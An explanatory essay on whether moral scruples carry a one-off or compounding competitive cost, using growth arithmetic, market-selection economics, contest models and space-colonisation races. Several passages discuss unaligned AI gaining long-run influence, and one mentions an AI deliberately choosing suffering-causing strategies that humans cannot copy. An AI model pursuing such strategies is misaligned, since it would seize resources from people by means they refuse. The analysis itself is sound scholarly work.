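# Whether moral scruples impose a compounding or a one-off competitive cost

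## What does it mean for a scruple to have a competitive cost?

A scruple is a refusal to use certain means, such as theft, deceit, exploitation or violence, even when they would bring an advantage. The competitive cost of a scruple matters in practice wherever agents compete for the same resources, whether they are firms, states or, in more recent writing, AI systems. Suppose two traders with equal capital and skill sell second-hand machines in the same town. One will not lie to customers about a machine's condition. The other will lie whenever a lie brings in more money than it costs. This second trader is an unconstrained rival, meaning a competitor with equal abilities and resources that will use any means that gives it an advantage. Where honesty is more profitable, after fines and lost customers, both traders are honest and the scruple makes no difference. It can have a competitive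 cost only in cases where a lie would have been more profitable.

The competitive cost in those cases can be one-off or compounding. A trader's share is its resources as a fraction of all competitors' resources, and each trader starts with half. Suppose the honest trader loses one big sale, ends the year with 90 where the rival has 100, and from then on both grow by 5 per cent a year. The honest trader's share falls to about 47 per cent and stays there. This is a one-off cost, which lowers an agent's resources by a fixed proportion and leaves its later growth rate unchanged. Now suppose instead that honesty loses the trader a few sales every year, so that the honest business grows by 4 per cent a year and the rival's by 5. The honest trader's share falls to about 28 per cent after a century and below 1 per cent after five centuries. This is a compounding cost, which keeps shrinking the agent's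 resources relative to the rival's for as long as it lasts. The growth gap is the rival's growth rate minus the scrupulous agent's, here one percentage point.

An agent with 47 per cent of the resources, or even 5 per cent, can still buy, bargain and spend on what it cares about, so others have to deal with it. An agent that keeps growing more slowly than its rivals eventually loses all of that, however small the difference in growth rates, unless the competition stops first. So if scruples carry a one-off cost, scrupulous agents survive in a competitive world, perhaps as a minority. If the cost compounds, they dwindle towards nothing, and a small annual loss ends up worse than a large single one.

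### Limits on means

Philosophers call a refusal of this kind a constraint, or a deontological constraint when it belongs to an ethics of duties. Under Portmore's strict definition in *Consequentializing Constraints*, a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it forbids an agent to commit one such act even to prevent two or more other people from each committing a comparable one. So the honest trader may not tell one lie even to stop two other traders from telling one each.

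The strictness of a constraint matters for competition. Someone who merely wants less lying in the world could lie to customers for ten years, drive their rival out of business and then run an honest market. For that person honesty is a postponable value, one that an agent can serve after the competition is over. A constraint against lying rules this plan out because it applies during the competition.

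*Bounded Morality* (2026), a paper that treats ethical theories as strategies for agents with limited computing power, puts the idea in the notation of optimisation. An agent has a set $A$ of available courses of action and picks the one that scores highest on some evaluation $T$. Deontology, in what the paper itself calls a caricature, appears as a set of hard limits that shrink $A$ to an admissible part of it, $A_{\text{adm}}$. The usual presumption that scruples are costly then follows in one line:

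$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{adm}}} T(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} T(a)$$

The best option in part of a set cannot score higher than the best option in the whole set. But this inequality applies to two agents who face the same scores, and other people may react to the scruple itself. If customers learn that one trader never lies, they may pay that trader more for the same machine, which changes every score. The growth gap can therefore be negative, and the size of the option set does not determine its sign.

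### The strategy-stealing assumption

A well-developed argument from AI safety research gives reason to expect that an agent's values make no difference to its competitive success. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which humans control 99 per cent of all resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals that people do not share, controls the other 1 per cent. One might hope that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes. That hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption: whatever strategy the unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much.

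Christiano calls this influence flexible because its holders can decide later what to do with it. He needs the qualification because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. Money is the simplest example. An AI that works for humans can follow an unaligned AI's business plan exactly, but put the profits in a different bank account. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the other player could have used.

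Christiano takes the supporting mathematics from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (2017). In her model, players each choose an action from the same list and receive a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions they also swap shares. Taylor proves that a coalition containing at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for some whole number $k$ above one, can secure at least $(k-1)/k$ of the total on average. To do this, the coalition divides into $k-1$ groups, each as large as the opposing bloc, and each group copies the bloc by picking its actions at random with the same probabilities. By symmetry, the groups and the bloc then have equal expected shares, so the bloc's expected share is at most $1/k$. Christiano's case of 99 human groups against one AI corresponds to $k = 100$. The case of the two traders corresponds to $k = 2$, and either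 trader can secure half the market on average by copying the other.

The theorem applies only to coalitions that include at least half the players and know their opponents' policy well enough to copy it. Minorities have no comparable guarantee, since Taylor also constructs a symmetric game in which any majority takes almost everything. A scrupulous minority facing a united majority could lose badly in such a game even if it dropped its scruples.

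A scruple also blocks a step in Taylor's proof. The step requires each group to act with the same probabilities as the opposing bloc, which an honest group cannot do if the bloc sometimes lies. The honest trader can copy the rival's prices, opening hours and choice of stock, but has to replace the lie with something else. The loss then depends on how good the best honest substitute is, which the theorem does not quantify. Because players in the model act once and collect their shares, even a precise figure would not show whether the loss happens once or every year.

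In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that the most effective way to gain resources might involve a great deal of suffering, or that an unaligned AI might deliberately choose such a method so that humans could not copy it. Christiano replied that he was unsure whether the deliberate version was possible. The motive makes sense, though, because a method gives no advantage once every competitor uses it, so an AI has reason to choose one that the others will refuse.

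### Other ways the symmetry can fail

Scruples are one entry in a longer list. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went through the possible failures of the assumption in 2025, and he put deontological constraints among them: an AI that wants only to make paperclips may be willing to lie, cheat and steal where a good agent is not. A close relative on his list is the strategy that wins by creating suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent counts as bad in itself and its competitor does not. (An agent that only weighs such harms might still accept some of them for a large enough gain. An agent under a constraint would not.)

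His remaining entries have little to do with refusing to use certain means. Good values may require protecting fragile biological humans, which gives an enemy something to threaten. Some agents may not care whether their successors keep their values, so they can skip the work of making sure. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, and agents that reflect less may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Carlsmith worries most about rivals that value only expansion.

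He distinguishes all of these from arms races and similar traps, in which every party would prefer that everyone agree to hold back. Agreement is much harder to reach when the asymmetry is in the parties' values. The lying trader gains from being the only liar, so he has no reason to agree to be honest unless the honest trader can offer him something in return or someone else can penalize lying.

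Carlsmith also admits that the exercise is a little unfair, because whoever draws up such a list gets to choose the rival. Across all possible value systems, it would be astonishing if none had an advantage over one's own. An actual competitor with bad aims may also have constraints, whether from pride, squeamishness or piety, and where both sides refuse the same means, the asymmetry disappears. The cost of a scruple is therefore highest against an unconstrained rival and will often be lower against a real one. Carlsmith still thinks that constraints deserve attention, since pursuing good ends may call for considerable ruthlessness.

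Making an AI system follow any chosen values may be difficult, and the precautions may slow it down or weaken it. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and it is easy to confuse with the cost of scruples. It comes first in Christiano's list of eleven ways the assumption could fail. If every sufficiently clever AI turned out to want paperclips, building one would be a good strategy for somebody who wants paperclips and useless to everybody else. Wei Dai's main objection also concerns the alignment tax. An AI that defers to its user's limited understanding may be unable to follow a plan the user could never have grasped, and will lose to one that plans freely.

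Anyone who wants an obedient AI faces the alignment tax, whether they are a gangster or a charity. The cost of a scruple comes from the content of the values, so it would remain even if the technical problem of alignment were solved. For example, evidence that safety testing delays a product is relevant to the alignment tax but has very little bearing on the cost of a scruple.

### Contests that are not zero-sum

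Taylor's proof requires a fixed total, so that whatever one side gains the other loses. Wei Dai constructed a small game to show what happens when the total isn't fixed. Players A and B compete for a prize that at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0, but A values a victory by B at 2, while B values a victory by A at 0.

Suppose that winning is worth 3 to either of two players, A and B, and ruin is worth 0, but losing to the other player is worth 2 to A and 0 to B. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If A passes, B has the same three options, and if both pass, a fair coin decides the winner. B would press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and the coin toss is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing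 is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A foresees this and surrenders, so B wins without pressing the button.

A has no chance of winning whichever agent goes first. If B does, it presses at once, because it knows that A would pass and leave the matter to the coin. In both versions, A has no scruple about pressing, but it minds ruin more than defeat. An agent can therefore be at a disadvantage purely because it cares what happens to the world if it loses, even when both sides have the same options and no means are forbidden. Defenders of the assumption can reply that a struggle over long-run resources is close to zero-sum, apart from war and a few other exceptions. Ordinary commerce is further from zero-sum, since a trader who cheats may frighten customers away and shrink the whole market.

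### A one-time advantage

In his 2019 post, Christiano considered agents that want other things besides long-run influence, and suggested looking only at their long-term preferences. People who care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does then count for a smaller fraction of the long-term total. He wrote that this may give the AI a "one-time advantage" but does not change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing. In the terms above, caring about the present is therefore a one-off cost.

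Wei Dai found this too glib. He was not sure that the advantage would come only once, and even if it did, humanity could still lose much of the universe's potential value. If people would on reflection have wanted to give the long term far more weight, the initial loss is a grave mistake that later growth at equal rates will not make up for. Christiano partly agreed. He also worried about people who neglect the long-term future, or who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a loss that happens only once can still be as large as nine-tenths of an agent's resources.

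It is less clear that Christiano's reasoning applies to scruples at all. His approximation in effect splits an agent's resources into a portion spent on present wants and a remainder that competes for the future on equal terms with everyone else's. This works if the agent spends the first portion only once. An agent that spends an extra tenth of its income every year reinvests less every year and so grows more slowly. A scruple doesn't allow even the initial split, because an honest trader can't set aside a tenth of the capital for honesty and lie when trading with the rest.

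## When does a cost compound, and when is it paid once?

Suppose an unconstrained rival starts with resources $R_0$ and grows at a rate $g$, while a scrupulous agent starts with $S_0$ and grows at $g-d$, where $d$ is the growth gap. After $t$ years they hold

$$R(t) = R_0\,e^{gt}, \qquad S(t) = S_0\,e^{(g-d)t}.$$

The agent's odds are its resources divided by its rival's. Dividing one expression by the other cancels $g$ and leaves

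$$\text{odds}(t) = \text{odds}(0)\times e^{-dt}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}.$$

The odds depend only on the gap between the two sides' growth rates and on how long it lasts, whether both grow at about 5 per cent a year or about 50.

From equal starts the odds begin at 1. The honest trader's one-off loss of 10 per cent takes them to 0.9, a share of 0.9/1.9, or 47.4 per cent. If instead the agent grows at 4.5 per cent a year against the rival's 5, its share falls to 37.8 per cent after 100 years, 7.6 per cent after 500 and 0.7 per cent after 1,000. (These rates are continuous. Compounding once a year, as with the two traders earlier, gives 38.3 per cent after a century instead of 37.8.)

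| Share from an equal start | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 10 per cent | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| One-off loss of 90 per cent | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Growth gap of 0.1 points | 47.5% | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| Growth gap of 0.5 points | 37.8% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Growth gap of 1 point | 26.9% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

A half-point gap in annual growth does more damage than a one-off loss of 10 per cent after about 21 years, and more than a one-off loss of 90 per cent after about 460. Over a short competition, the one-off loss can do more damage. Someone who expects the contest to end in thirty years should prefer the half-point gap to losing half their resources at the start.

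The gap need not stay the same from year to year. If it varies, the odds depend on its running total:

$$\ln \text{odds}(t) = \ln \text{odds}(0) - \int_0^t d(u)\,du.$$

A cost is one-off in the long run if this total settles at a finite number. For example, if the gap starts at half a point and halves every 20 years, the total comes to about 0.144 and the agent's share levels off at 46.4 per cent. But a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ has no finite total, so the odds still go to zero, only much more slowly.

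### Losses that come out of consumption

A yearly loss of income need not produce a growth gap at all. In the simplest model of growth, an agent earns a return $r$ on its resources, reinvests a fraction $s$ of what it earns and consumes the rest, so that

$$g = s \times r.$$

An agent with 100 units and a 10 per cent return earns 10. If it reinvests 5 and consumes 5, it grows at 5 per cent a year. Now suppose a scruple permanently costs it a tenth of its income, so it earns 9. If it still reinvests half, it grows at 4.5 per cent and its share shrinks as in the table. But if it reinvests 5 of the 9, a savings rate of 55.6 per cent, it still grows at 5 per cent and keeps its share. Its consumption falls from 5 to 4 and remains a fifth lower than it would have been without the scruple.

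This remedy is limited because the agent can't save more than all of its income. If the scruple takes a fraction $\lambda$ of income, the agent has to save a share of its remaining income that is $1/(1-\lambda)$ times the share its rival saves. If the scruple takes a tenth, the agent can keep pace with any rival that saves up to 90 per cent. A rival that saves 100 per cent grows at 10 per cent a year, while the agent can grow at most 9 per cent, even if it postpones all consumption. The agent then shrinks relative to its rival, unless limits on the room for expansion slow both first. Carlsmith's most worrying competitor, the one that values only expansion, saves all of its income.

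The competitive cost of a scruple depends partly on how much the rival saves. If the rival consumes a lot, an agent can offset the cost of its scruples by consuming less. The rival may respond by saving more, but then it too gives up something it wants.

### Which investors survive in a market

Economists have worked out a more careful version of this trade-off for financial markets, where they asked whether people who invest badly are weeded out. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarise their proof from *Evolution and market behavior* (1992), which covers traders who follow fixed rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets. Wealth shifts towards the traders whose rules give their share of wealth the highest expected growth rate, and if exactly one trader has the highest rate, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader can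 reach the highest rate by saving at least as much as anyone else and dividing the savings in proportion to the true probabilities of the outcomes on which the assets pay.

Their later work replaced fixed rules with traders who plan ahead. Each has beliefs about what will happen and a discount factor $\beta$, a number below one that measures how much the trader cares about next period's consumption compared with this period's. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that beliefs and discount factors alone determine who survives when markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome. Attitudes to risk make no difference. For the simplest case, in which each period is an independent draw from the same probabilities $\rho$, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader $i$ a survival index

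$$s_i = \log \beta_i - I_\rho(\rho^i), \qquad I_\rho(\rho^i)=\sum_k \rho_k \log\frac{\rho_k}{\rho^i_k},$$

where $\rho^i$ stands for the trader's beliefs and $I$ measures how far they are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest one present vanishes, in the sense that its consumption goes to zero.

Suppose a coin is fair, one trader knows this, and another thinks it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Both have logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction) and are equally patient. Each bets on heads and tails in proportion to its beliefs. Every head multiplies the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's by 0.6/0.5, and every tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5. One of each multiplies it by 0.96, so if the traders start with equal wealth, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.13 after 50 heads and 50 tails. This growth gap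 of about 2 per cent per toss equals the difference between their survival indices. But if the mistaken trader is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 against 0.95, its index is higher (about −0.041 against −0.051) and the accurate trader vanishes. The mistaken trader's patience outweighs its error, much as extra saving outweighed the lost tenth of income.

These models don't include theft or lying, so they apply to scruples only by analogy. A scruple, like a mistaken belief, leads an agent to pass up profitable opportunities, and the effect in the market is the same whatever the agent's reason. The theorems also depend on strong assumptions. They require a finite number of traders who live forever and value their consumption period by period, and an economy whose total resources stay between fixed bounds.

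That last condition matters here because the question is about growth. Blume and Easley show that in an economy growing fast enough, a trader with the lower index can end up with everything if it minds uneven consumption less than the others do, because the others expect to be richer later and consume more now. When markets are incomplete, over-optimistic traders can push asset prices so high that sensible traders consume more now, save less, and disappear as a result. Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, drops the assumption that people value each period's consumption separately and finds cases in which accurate and inaccurate investors both survive permanently.

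The share formula holds in all these cases, since it is only arithmetic. But the cases cast doubt on inferring an agent's growth rate from its character alone, because an agent's savings depend on prices, and prices depend on who else is in the market.

### Delays

Some scruples cause delays. A company that refuses to use stolen designs may have to develop its own, and so enter a market two years after a rival that stole them. If it then grows just as fast as the rival, it will stay two years behind. A delay of $\tau$ years therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{-g\tau}$ only once.

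The common growth rate does matter here. A two-year delay leaves a share of 47.5 per cent at 5 per cent growth, but only 11.9 per cent at 100 per cent growth. A delay that would hardly matter in an ordinary economy could take away most of an agent's share in a very fast-growing one, although the cost is still one-off. The cost compounds if the delay recurs. An agent that stops growing for two years in every twenty loses a tenth of its growth, which at 5 per cent is again the half-point gap.

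All this assumes that growth is exponential, in which case countries growing at the same rate keep their relative sizes. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) considers superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as an economy gets larger. He thinks this is possible once AI can do whatever people can. An initial lead would then keep widening.

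On the simplest such path, the growth rate is proportional to size, so resources are inversely proportional to the time left before a date at which the curve becomes infinite. Suppose the rival is 20 years from that date and the agent is two years behind. The agent then has 20/22 of the rival's resources, or 47.6 per cent of their combined total. When the rival has two years left, the agent has four, and its share is 33.3 per cent. When the rival has half a year left, the agent's share is 16.7 per cent. No real economy could follow such a curve all the way, but for as long as one does, a single delay behaves like a compounding cost. So does a single loss of resources, because losing 10 per cent when 20 years remain is equivalent to a delay of about 2.2 years.

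Davidson concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, though only if it tried hard to, and he sets aside the chance that others would stop it by force. An older view holds that technological leads tend to shrink. A report by RAND, an American policy research institute, describes one position on advanced AI in which rivals invest and imitate until early advantages wear away, and another in which the leader finds a way to make its advantage permanent.

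Imitation can stop an agent from falling ever further behind, even if its scruples slow its growth permanently. Suppose the scruples reduce its growth by half a percentage point a year, while imitation makes up 2 per cent of its shortfall each year, measured on the logarithm of the odds. The agent has more to copy as it falls further behind, so the shortfall grows only until the two effects balance, at $\ln \text{odds} = -0.005/0.02 = -0.25$, which is a share of 43.8 per cent. This works only if the rival's advantage lies in methods that the agent is willing to copy, so imitation will not erode a lead that comes from continuing theft.

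### A yearly risk of ruin

An agent may grow as fast as its rival but face a small extra chance each year of losing everything. For example, a country that refuses to spy on its neighbours might be slightly more likely to miss the preparations for an attack. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. With a yearly risk $h$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is about $e^{-ht}$, so the agent's expected resources shrink relative to a safe rival's as they would if its growth rate were lower by $h$.

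A lucky agent's share doesn't decline at all. For a group of agents, the outcome depends heavily on whether they are all exposed to the same risk. In the model in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), rational investors all choose the same diversified portfolio because it gives each of them the best chance of avoiding a catastrophic loss. A severe enough downturn then eliminates all of them together. Irrational investors fail to diversify, so more of them go bankrupt in ordinary times, but their bets are separate and some of them survive every crash. Agents who share a scruple could also be eliminated together if it gives them all the same weak point.

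Some independent risk-takers are guaranteed to survive only if there are infinitely many of them. Blume and Easley object to a similar step in an argument by the economist Bradford DeLong and his colleagues about badly informed traders. In any finite group, if each member's share eventually goes to zero, the group's share does too. If fifty agents each run an independent annual risk of 0.1 per cent, at least one will almost certainly be left after 1,000 years, but almost certainly none will be left after 10,000 years unless new ones have replaced them.

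Unconstrained agents run risks of their own, such as the sudden collapse of a fraud, and these may well be larger. If the rival grows at 5 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent yearly chance of ruin through exposure, its expected resources grow at about 4 per cent, more slowly than those of a safe agent growing at 4.5 per cent. Even legitimate profit-seeking can lead to bankruptcy. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such firms keep only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them, while firms with other policies have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

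A dishonest scheme can be profitable on average and still shrink the resources of an agent that repeatedly stakes everything on it. Suppose a scheme adds 50 per cent to an agent's resources when it works and takes away 40 per cent when it fails, with equal chances. The average gain is 5 per cent each time, but one success and one failure multiply resources by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent that keeps staking everything will almost certainly dwindle. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier, which is what the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on a bet, maximises. Robin Hanson's *Dreamtime Finance* describes the rule as close to the investment plan that would win an evolutionary competition. A rival that takes every gamble with a positive average return is therefore less dangerous than one that also protects its long-run growth.

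### Contests that small leads decide

So far a one-off cost has been survivable. It may not be if the agents meet in a single decisive struggle, such as a war, a lawsuit or a race for a patent. The standard tool for these is a contest function, which turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes the commonest form, due to Gordon Tullock, as

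$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^m,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two efforts, $p_1$ and $p_2$ the chances of winning, and $m$ measures how much a difference in effort matters.

Suppose a scruple leaves one side with 10 per cent less effort to put in than its rival. With $m=1$, its chance of winning is 47.4 per cent, the same as its share of the combined effort. With $m=10$, its odds fall to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, which gives it a 26 per cent chance of winning. As $m$ grows without limit, its chance approaches zero.

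Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, survey the uses of these functions, from advertising to war, and explain that the exponent can be interpreted as a measure of noise. When it is low, luck matters much more than effort, and near zero the winner is chosen almost at random. When it is high, small differences in effort decide the outcome. They also discuss why contest functions are hard to estimate from data, partly because effort is itself a choice. An exponent of 10 should therefore be treated as an illustration of a very decisive contest, not as an estimate of how wars or patent races usually go.

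In the model of *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), the winner takes everything both sides had, leaving the loser with nothing to rebuild from. Under this rule, an exponent above 1 raises the richer side's expected share, and one below 1 raises the poorer side's. At exactly 1, an agent with 47.4 per cent of the resources has a 47.4 per cent chance of ending up with all of them, so its expected share is unchanged. At 10, its expected share falls to 26 per cent.

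Tullock's form depends only on the ratio of efforts, so the same percentage shortfall matters equally in small contests and large ones. Hirshleifer argues that the absolute difference may matter instead, and proposes

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(C_2-C_1)}}.$$

With $k = 0.04$, a side that brings 90 units against 100 has a 40 per cent chance of winning. If both sides grow tenfold, to 900 and 1,000, the weaker side's chance falls below 2 per cent. Under the difference form, then, a one-off proportional loss becomes more dangerous as the competitors grow, even though the agent's share stays the same. Hirshleifer thinks this form suits struggles with refuges, imperfect information and tired victors, where a side that makes no effort still keeps something, and that the ratio form better fits an open battlefield where everyone is well informed.

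Models of races to build powerful AI often have this winner-takes-all structure, although they deal with safety precautions and so with the alignment tax. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes one by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which the firm with the highest score wins outright. Each firm can improve its chances by cutting back on safety, which encourages the others to do the same. *To regulate or not* (2019) distinguishes two disadvantages that careful developers face, extra expense and slower progress. The same distinction applies to scruples. An agent that can afford the extra expense may still win the race, but one that moves at nine-tenths of its rival's speed will lose unless something stops the rival.

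### The growth gap as a sum

For contests that continue, the sign and size of $d$ decide almost everything. It helps to split it into three parts:

$$d = G - T - P.$$

$G$ is the growth that the rival gains from forbidden means, beyond what the best permitted substitute would give it. $T$ is the growth it loses because others trust it less, so customers pay less, partners stay away, and staff leave. $P$ is the growth it loses to expected punishment, whether from courts or from victims who retaliate. The equation is an accounting identity, true by definition as long as each effect of using the forbidden means is counted under exactly one of the three terms.

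Suppose using forbidden means adds 1 percentage point a year to the rival's growth, and the resulting mistrust subtracts 0.3. A 2 per cent annual chance of a fine worth a tenth of the rival's resources subtracts about another 0.2. The rival then grows 0.5 points a year faster than the scrupulous agent, which starts with half the total resources and has 0.7 per cent after 1,000 years. If the chance of a fine rises to 7 per cent a year, the gap is roughly zero and the agent keeps its half. Above that, the rival's share shrinks. A modest change in detection can therefore reverse the long-run outcome even if each theft still looks worthwhile on its own.

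*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) contains a small model of the same balance. In each round, two developers divide a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. A careless developer is faster, but with some probability its carelessness is discovered and it gets nothing that round. If carelessness makes it one and a half times as fast as a careful competitor, it gets 60 per cent of the benefit when it isn't discovered, compared with the half it would get by being careful. Ignoring the cost of precautions, it does worse on average by being careless if the chance of discovery is above one in six.

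Multiplying the chance of a penalty by its size works well for modest fines, but it understates the damage from penalties that could ruin the rival, for the reasons given above. All three terms can also change over time, for instance if theft becomes less profitable once thieves are common, and then their running total is what matters.

Each term refers to growth, but evidence about real firms and countries often measures profits or losses in a given year. We can only work out how a loss of profit affects growth if we know where the lost money would have gone. Suppose a firm earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, reinvests half of that and loses 3 per cent of its profit by refusing to pay bribes. If its owners absorb the loss by accepting smaller dividends, the firm still grows at 5 per cent a year. If the whole loss comes out of investment, it grows at 4.7 per cent. Against a rival that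 starts at the same size and grows at 5 per cent, its share would then fall from a half to about 5 per cent over a thousand years.

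## Can a scrupulous agent postpone its values and keep pace?

A firm can pay for its scruples without growing more slowly if its owners accept smaller dividends. In the extreme case, an agent could postpone everything it values until the competition is over. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, argued that this would put the agent at almost no disadvantage, even in a race to settle the universe.

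He imagines two advanced civilizations that start spreading from neighbouring stars into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians stopped at each star to create happy people, the Locusts would reach nearly everything first. But the Eudaimonians can instead expand at close to maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turn their resources to welfare.

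### What it costs to carry an instruction

The fastest way to spread is probably by self-replicating probe, a machine that lands near a star, builds copies of itself from local material and launches them at the next stars. Even a Locust probe needs an AI system, star maps and a large technical library, which Shulman thinks might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create happy lives eventually, or to obey later messages from home, might add one part in a billion to that data. Most of a probe's mass is engine, fuel and machinery, so the loss of speed would be smaller still, perhaps one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. That gap, less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light, would matter far less than chance differences in the spacing of stars.

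The instruction also has to survive billions of years of copying. Shulman expects serious mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer in digital probes than in living things, because probes can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors.

His second premise is that reachable space is finite. The universe is expanding, and galaxies recede faster the further away they are, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years. If unclaimed resources extended forever in all directions, any speed penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything. Because space is limited, the race ends before a penalty of a trillionth can add up to much. In the share formula, both the growth gap and the time it lasts are limited.

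The Eudaimonians can also copy the Locusts' wastefulness. Colonists might take whole solar systems apart to build slightly faster rockets, and Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do this too at first, as long as the extra speed gained them more resources than it consumed. They would stop as unclaimed galaxies ran out, and would have no reason to use up the last ones they settled.

Postponing can even be an advantage. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people who care about the future as much as the present save more, so their share of wealth should grow. It adds that the important decisions may come too early for this growth to matter much, and that patient people can also be selfish or have a misguided ideology.

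### Hanson's frontier

In a comment, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Shulman that a group that starts with a large part of the frontier can end up with a large part of the resources nobody has burned, if it competes as aggressively as everyone else and uses a star's resources for its own ends only once that star is too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. A reply pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

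Hanson also recommended a passage on staying behind in his own work on interstellar colonization, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. It describes a wave of colonists about a million years from now, when technology has stopped improving and is almost equally available to everyone. Useful resources lie in scattered "oases", such as stars, separated by nearly empty space. Colonists move from one oasis to the next by sending out "seeds", most of which never arrive. Anyone with a slower strategy drops out of the leading edge, so those who remain there behave in much the same way and spend very little on luxuries. Hanson gives these assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

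Colonists who put everything into the race would leave mostly wreckage and abandoned oases far behind the edge. But a lineage can keep up for a long time while occasionally leaving a few settlers at an oasis that has already fallen far behind. Hanson thinks competition selects against this only weakly. He also assumes that conquering a developed oasis would take more resources than the oasis is worth, so the settlers can keep what they have.

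Suppose the Eudaimonians make up a tenth of the leading edge and leave settlers at one oasis in ten, while the Locusts make up the rest and leave settlers at one in a thousand. The Eudaimonians then hold about 92 per cent of the settled oases, and a rival that spends everything on speed ends up owning very little. But the example assumes that leaving settlers behind doesn't slow the Eudaimonians down, and even a slight slowdown may undo this result if the race is long enough.

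### How much speed the slower side can afford to lose

Neither Shulman nor Hanson works out how small the penalty has to be, but some simple geometry gives an idea. The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic and come from neither of them. Suppose two civilizations start at the same moment at a distance $D$ from each other, travel in straight lines and keep whatever they reach first. The slower one travels at $k = 1-p$ times its rival's speed, where $p$ is the speed penalty. It wins every point whose distance from its home is less than $k$ times the distance from its rival's home. Those points form a ball of radius

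$$R = \frac{kD}{1-k^2} \approx \frac{D}{2p}.$$

If the two sides start 10 light-years apart and the penalty is 1 per cent, the scrupulous agent gets a ball with a radius of about 500 light-years, and the rival gets everything outside it. The ball extends only about 5 light-years towards the rival and about 990 light-years in the opposite direction, where the rival finally overtakes. If the penalty is one part in a trillion, the radius is 5 trillion light-years, far more than anyone can reach, and the two sides split the reachable universe almost equally.

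This calculation lets the rival fly straight through the slower side's territory to reach the space behind it. In Hanson's model that may be impossible, because seeds have to stop often to rebuild and settled oases can repel them. A rival that has to go round instead follows the border, which moves away from the slower side's home at $k$ times the rival's own speed. Starting from the direction at right angles to the line between the two homes, and turning through an angle $\theta$ (in radians) towards the far side, the border lies at a distance

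$$r(\theta) = \frac{kD}{\sqrt{1-k^2}}\; e^{\,k\theta/\sqrt{1-k^2}}.$$

With the same 1 per cent penalty, this distance grows from 70 light-years at the side to about 4.3 million light-years directly behind. The table shows the slower side's share of all space within 10 billion light-years when the two sides start 10 light-years apart.

| Speed penalty | Share if the rival can pass through | Share if the rival must go round |
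|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 per cent | under 0.01% | 15% |
| One part in a million | under 0.01% | 49% |
| One part in a billion | 12.5% | just under 50% |
| One part in a trillion | 49.96% | just under 50% |

Shulman's conclusion holds in both columns, but if the rival can pass through, it depends heavily on his estimate of the penalty. A speed penalty of one part in a billion, the same proportion he allows for the extra data, would leave the Eudaimonians with an eighth of the total. If they can block the way, the conclusion holds even if they are about a million times less efficient. The starting distance also matters, because civilizations that began 10 million light-years apart instead of 10 could bear a penalty a million times larger before the ball shrank to the same size.

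### Refusals that bind during the race

Shulman's argument shows that the Eudaimonians lose very little if they put off creating happy lives. It leaves open how much an agent loses by refusing to harm or deceive, because a scruple can't be put off. That loss depends on which methods give an advantage in the race.

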